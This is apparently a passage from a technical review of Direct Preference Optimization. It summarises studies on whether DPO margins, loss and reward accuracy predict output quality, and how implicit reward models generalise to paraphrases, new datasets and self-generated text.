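Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, because they tracked both a margin and the quality of generated text. They trained two Cohere models, Command R 7B and 35B, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six values of each loss's main coefficient. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs.

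The margin in the study was the length-averaged raw margin on validation pairs, which differs from the margin in a TRL log. A private reward model scored output quality on 433 prompts, comparing the responses with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models.

The runs with the largest margins did not produce the best responses. With DPO and IPO, very large margins coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the UltraFeedback epoch. The best models also did not always combine the highest likelihood for chosen responses with the lowest for rejected ones.

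The likelihood of the chosen responses had a curved relationship with the win probability. A quadratic fit had 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, but reductions this large suggest that the best likelihood is somewhere in the middle. Shi and colleagues found that higher likelihoods were associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower ones with more varied text and better performance on new prompts.

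They propose two warning signs that don't appear in a log of margins, both calculated from the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is that the entropy of these tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them, rises and then falls. It rises as chosen responses lose probability, because their tokens are still the most likely, but by less. If it then starts to fall, other tokens have become the most likely. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random and can cause the model to switch languages mid-response.

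The study relies on a reward model, which is an imperfect judge, and covers one family of models. Unlike the studies of accuracy, though, it records the size of the margin, so it can show that a larger margin was sometimes worse.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests whether individual pairs with larger margins also differ more in quality. At the optimum, the scaled margin equals the reward gap, so the margin should rise with the difference in quality. The study trained Llama 3.2 3B and compared its implicit reward differences with the differences in UltraFeedback scores.

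| Training method | Correlation with score difference (Pearson) | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Reward accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO-margin-1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 71.2% |
| DPO-margin-gt, which uses the true score differences in training | 0.34 | 0.35 | 71.9% |

A correlation of 0.29 means that score differences account for less than a tenth of the variation in margins. Giving the method the true differences raised this to only about 12%. Part of the shortfall must come from errors in the scores, which a model assigned. Still, a developer who reads a margin of 20 nats as a stronger preference than one of 10 will often be mistaken.

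One version of the study's method had the best accuracy, about 8 points above the nearest baseline, but a different version had the highest correlations. Ordering pairs correctly and estimating how strong the preferences are turned out to be different skills, and reward accuracy measures only the first.

### Loss and reward accuracy on newer models

Even when the preferences are known exactly, a policy with a lower DPO loss than another can also have a lower win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots loss against win rate for many policies under Bradley–Terry preferences and finds such pairs. The loss depends on how accurately a policy's implicit rewards predict preferences, while the win rate depends on what the policy writes.

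The earlier example with two prompts shows how this happens. The trained policy, with margins of 6 and −2 nats, had a much higher loss than the reference model, but it would win about 52% of comparisons against responses drawn from that model. Most of its loss comes from the large error on the second prompt, while its win rate falls slightly less on that prompt than it rises on the first.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested how much this matters for current models. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the DPO data for the instruction-tuned Olmo models, varying the learning rate and β across 70 runs. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks, with a model as judge, and on seven fixed benchmarks covering science, mathematics, common sense and instruction following.

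The choice of settings had large effects. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best run would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst runs were worse than the SFT model they started from. A developer who could identify good runs from the log would therefore benefit greatly.

The loss on 1,300 held-out pairs was a poor way to choose among runs. Mahadik and colleagues rate each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best run at a given model size and 1 for the worst. Choosing the run with the lowest held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed ones. For the smallest model, it picked the run that scored worst on chat. Pooled over the five sizes, the rank correlation between lower loss and better scores was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for the fixed benchmarks.

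Part of the problem could be that the loss depends on β, which makes it hard to compare between runs. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates within each β, and did the same for the training reward accuracy that TRL logs. The table gives the rank correlations with the average over all eleven benchmarks. For comparison, the last column correlates the benchmark average after 600 steps, about 30% of training, with the final average.

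| Qwen3 model | Lower held-out loss, same β | Reward accuracy, same β | Benchmark average after 600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Reward accuracy ranked the runs almost perfectly for the two smallest models but was useless or misleading for the larger ones. The learning rate is a likely reason. A higher rate usually raises reward accuracy at any model size because it fits the training pairs better, but the best rate for the chat benchmarks fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. If so, the logged margin would be misleading in the same way, because a higher rate also produces larger margins.

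Neither the loss nor reward accuracy measures the margin directly. Each comparison at a fixed β covers only a few learning rates, and each run used a single training seed, so the exact correlations are uncertain. The scores for the 0.6B model are also doubtful, because two judges' chat rankings had a correlation of −0.27 for that model, compared with 0.90 or more for every larger model.

The last column suggests that developers would learn more from testing the model's own output early in training than from studying the training log. At four of the five sizes, these early tests predicted the final order of the runs better than the held-out loss did at the end of training, and at 14B they did about as well. For the 4B model, the run with the best average at step 600 also finished first. However, evaluating every checkpoint with two judges took about 29% of the study's combined GPU time for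 training and evaluation.

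## Does a margin measured on one set of pairs hold on new prompts and responses?

A good held-out margin is fairly strong evidence that the margin will hold on new prompts from the same source. It is weaker evidence for reworded responses and unreliable evidence for other datasets. For text that the tuned model writes itself, a developer can't interpret the margin without new labels from outside the model.

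Any tuned policy can act as a reward model, because its implicit rewards rank the responses to a prompt. Most researchers test whether that ranking generalises by measuring reward accuracy on new pairs. They often compare the result with the accuracy of a reward model trained separately on the same data.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, built both kinds from the same language models, with the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss. Only the formula for the reward differs. The implicit reward is DPO's scaled log-ratio, while the explicit reward is

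u · h(x,y)

Here h(x,y) is the network's hidden embedding after the whole prompt and response, and u is a vector of learned weights. The explicit reward depends on the response only through this one embedding. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, so the exact words affect it directly.

### New prompts with familiar responses

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, followed the margin of each pair through training. They assumed one-token responses and updated only the last layer, which turns the prompt's hidden embedding g(x) into token scores. The scaled margin of pair j then grows at a rate proportional to

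Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · sᵢⱼ · ( g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ) )

The sum runs over the training pairs, and rᵢ is the scaled margin of pair i. The factor sᵢⱼ is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, −2 if the tokens are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. The same formula applies when pair j is not in the training data.

Suppose there is only one training pair, all embeddings have length 1, and training has raised the pair's scaled margin to 1.1. The formula then gives these margins for new pairs.

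| Prompt of the new pair | Responses of the new pair | Embedding similarity | Scaled margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar | Same | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated | Same | 0 | 0 |
| Similar | Swapped | 0.9 | −0.99 |
| Similar | Different tokens | 0.9 | 0 |

To turn this into a guarantee, Im and Li assume that prompts form two clusters for each concept, such as statements for and against taking risks. At a certain early point in training, every training pair then has a scaled margin between 0.03 and 1.10 with high probability. With K concepts and Q examples per cluster, the share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less is at most

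2KQ² · exp( −Q^(1/4) / 6 )

Even with one concept, this bound drops below 100% only once each cluster has about 5.6 billion examples. Im and Li also derive a tighter version, but the growth formula is more useful in practice than the simplified bound.

Their experiment broadly supports the formula. They trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would make a given statement, with training data covering between 1 and 16 personality traits and views. When the data covered more of them, the average margin grew more slowly on both training statements and new ones. A smaller margin after the same number of steps may therefore reflect more varied data rather than worse learning. The experiment only loosely matches the theory, because the theorem requires different concepts to have different response pairs, while this task uses "Yes" and "No" throughout.

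A positive held-out margin is therefore evidence that the margin will also be positive on new prompts that resemble the training prompts and have similar answers. The last row of the table shows why this may not hold for answers worded differently.

### New wording

In almost the same setting, Razin and colleagues prove that if training updates only the last layer and every response is one token, the scores of tokens outside the training pairs never change. If the training pairs contain only "yes" and "no", for example, the margin of "sure" over "never" stays at zero, even as the training loss approaches zero and the training margin grows without limit. Reward accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, counting ties as half.

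An explicit reward model can do better here, because its hidden embeddings for "sure" and "yes" may be similar. Razin and colleagues prove that, with enough training, such a model correctly orders every new pair that the widest-gap separator of the training embeddings orders correctly. How many pairs this covers depends on how well the embeddings capture meaning.

Training can lower the implicit reward of a synonym of the chosen response. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "sure" 0.3 and "no" 0.1. A small training step on a pair with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected raises the score of "yes" by one unit, lowers that of "no" by the same amount and leaves "sure" unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.5 units, while those of "sure" and "no" fall by 0.5 and 1.5.

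In longer responses, each token of the new text interacts with each token of the training text. When the embeddings are similar, a token in the chosen response raises the new response's reward if it matches the token in the new response. If the two tokens differ, it tends to lower the reward when each is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. The chosen responses included "A truthful reply is yes" and the rejected ones "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. The researchers then switched to paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked only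 about 2% correctly.

The choice of paraphrases may exaggerate this collapse. Half of the rejected templates in training began with "My", and so did both paraphrases of the chosen response. DPO may therefore have trained the model to penalise the paraphrases' first word. That would show reliance on surface wording, but 2% is not a reasonable estimate for ordinary paraphrases.

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses with as little word overlap as possible and translated them into French and Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases checked by hand, one changed the meaning.

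| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
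| RewardMATH | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

On the reworded UltraFeedback pairs, the implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones, but their accuracy fell by less, 4.4 points compared with 8.7. Most of the accuracy gap was already present on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test pairs are also a kind of rewording, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but the implicit models may instead have learned less from the 2,000 training pairs.

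In the RewardMATH results, implicit and explicit models both scored 97% on pairs from the training source. On another mathematics dataset, the implicit models fell almost to chance, while the explicit ones scored 98.8%. Differences between the datasets other than wording may have contributed.

The margins in this table are the average absolute difference between the two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so they ignore sign. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The implicit margin of 1.04 on the other mathematics dataset is therefore close to what random scores would give, yet larger than the 0.81 margin where accuracy was 64.6%. A large absolute margin on new pairs shows that the model scores the two responses differently, but not that it scores the right one higher.

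Razin and colleagues also tested whether two differences between the formulas explained the gap. Training explicit models on the embeddings of every token did not remove it, nor did dropping the reference model from the implicit reward. A developer who expects varied wording should therefore paraphrase some held-out responses and measure the signed margin and accuracy again. If both hold up, the ordering probably depends on more than the words in the dataset.

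### Is generating harder than judging?

A competing explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model seems to need to generate good answers as well as judge them, because its rewards come from its own probabilities. If generating is harder than judging, implicit models should do worse.

Razin and colleagues refute this argument with a counterexample. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In the resulting model, every correct response has a scaled implicit reward exactly δ above every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times what it was in the reference model.

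With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, the margin is 10 nats and the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the new policy answers correctly about once in 45 million. The new policy has a reward accuracy of 100% on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, but it almost never answers correctly.

The researchers then showed that training can lead to such a policy. They trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. On 200 test pairs, the implicit models scored 99.3% and the explicit ones 98.0%. The researchers also sampled one route from the implicit models for each training and test prompt, and none was correct.

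This is convincing evidence that learning to judge does not require learning to generate. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may help explain why DPO models often produce worse text than RLHF models, but they object to using it to explain the gap in reward accuracy.

### Other datasets and domains

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found a gap between models' results on their own datasets and on new ones. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on each of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five others. The results are averages over the nine combinations of model and training dataset.

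| Reward model | Accuracy on the training dataset's held-out pairs | Accuracy on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

Both kinds of reward model lost at least 10 points of accuracy, so much of the problem is not specific to implicit rewards. But the implicit models lost about 3 points more, though the two kinds were equally accurate on familiar data. For Gemma 7B trained on Anthropic's dialogues, the implicit model scored higher on held-out dialogues (75.3% to 71.7%) but lower on other datasets (66.3% to 68.3%), so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that generalised worse.

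Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 8B models wrote new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

The two studies disagree about mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models of Razin and colleagues beat the explicit ones by 10 points. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a Gemma 2B implicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, while the explicit model scored 83.0%. The two studies' implicit scores are almost the same, so the disagreement comes mainly from the explicit models. Lin and colleagues trained their explicit models on about 100,000 examples, compared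 with 2,000 in the other study, which may be why those models did better, although the test sets and models also differ.

However, more data does not settle the question. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, the implicit model led on reasoning, 73.6% to 62.0%.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether rewards depend on what the user asks for. Language models wrote four responses to each task in different styles, such as terse and formal or casual and detailed. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response, so each response is the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would order exactly 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

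| Model | Pairs in the right order | Best of four chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO, as an implicit reward model | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B explicit reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |

The implicit model was only slightly better than one that ignored the prompt. The best of the 24 configurations ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, so the benchmark is hard for explicit models too. Zhou and Li tested only two DPO models, and language models wrote all the responses. Even so, the design exposes a weakness that an ordinary held-out margin can hide. A policy that has learned to favour detailed answers in general can have a large margin on a dataset where raters usually prefer detail, but that preference doesn't help it on this benchmark.

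A claim about a new domain therefore requires a margin measured on pairs from that domain, even if the margin on the original dataset is high. The evidence shows that accuracy on familiar pairs poorly predicts how well implicit rewards will transfer, though it doesn't show that they always transfer worse.

### Responses written by the tuned model

A margin on text that the policy would never write may have no visible effect on its output. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with single tokens. The paper compares Llama with Gemma using their log-ratio, because the log-ratio between any two language models can be read as an implicit reward, even if neither was trained from the other. The largest raw differences often came from tokens that neither model would ever produce.

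If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2 nats, but the models' outputs don't noticeably differ as a result. A token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 has a log-ratio of only 0.5 nats, yet users would see the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.00000005 for the rare token and 0.2 for the common one. This weighting works for single tokens but not for long responses, whose probabilities are all tiny.

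Sampling from the policy avoids this problem, but the new pairs need labels. If the policy's own implicit reward supplies them, its reward accuracy on those pairs is 100% by construction. Training on them also adds no information about what people prefer. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's scaled implicit reward, and DPO with the same β fits them perfectly. If the original reference model stays in place, the result is the policy that supplied the labels. If the current policy π becomes the new reference, the closed form gives

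π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Every margin relative to the original reference model has doubled, as if β had been half as large. In practice, self-labelling may still help, because training on the new prompts can extend a useful preference to cases the original pairs did not cover.

Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2B. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback had already raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two rounds with labels from that DPO model's implicit reward raised it to 11.1%, while two rounds with labels from an explicit reward model instead raised it to 13.9%.

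Reusing the implicit reward gave a small improvement, but an explicit reward model trained on the same original pairs gave nearly four times the improvement. The experiment used one small model and had no error bars. Self-labelling can also reinforce the preference for longer responses described earlier.

To use the margin as evidence about the policy's own text, a developer should sample pairs from the current policy and have people or an independent judge label them. A positive margin then shows that the policy has moved towards the better of its own responses on average. The developer has to repeat the sampling and labelling after further training.
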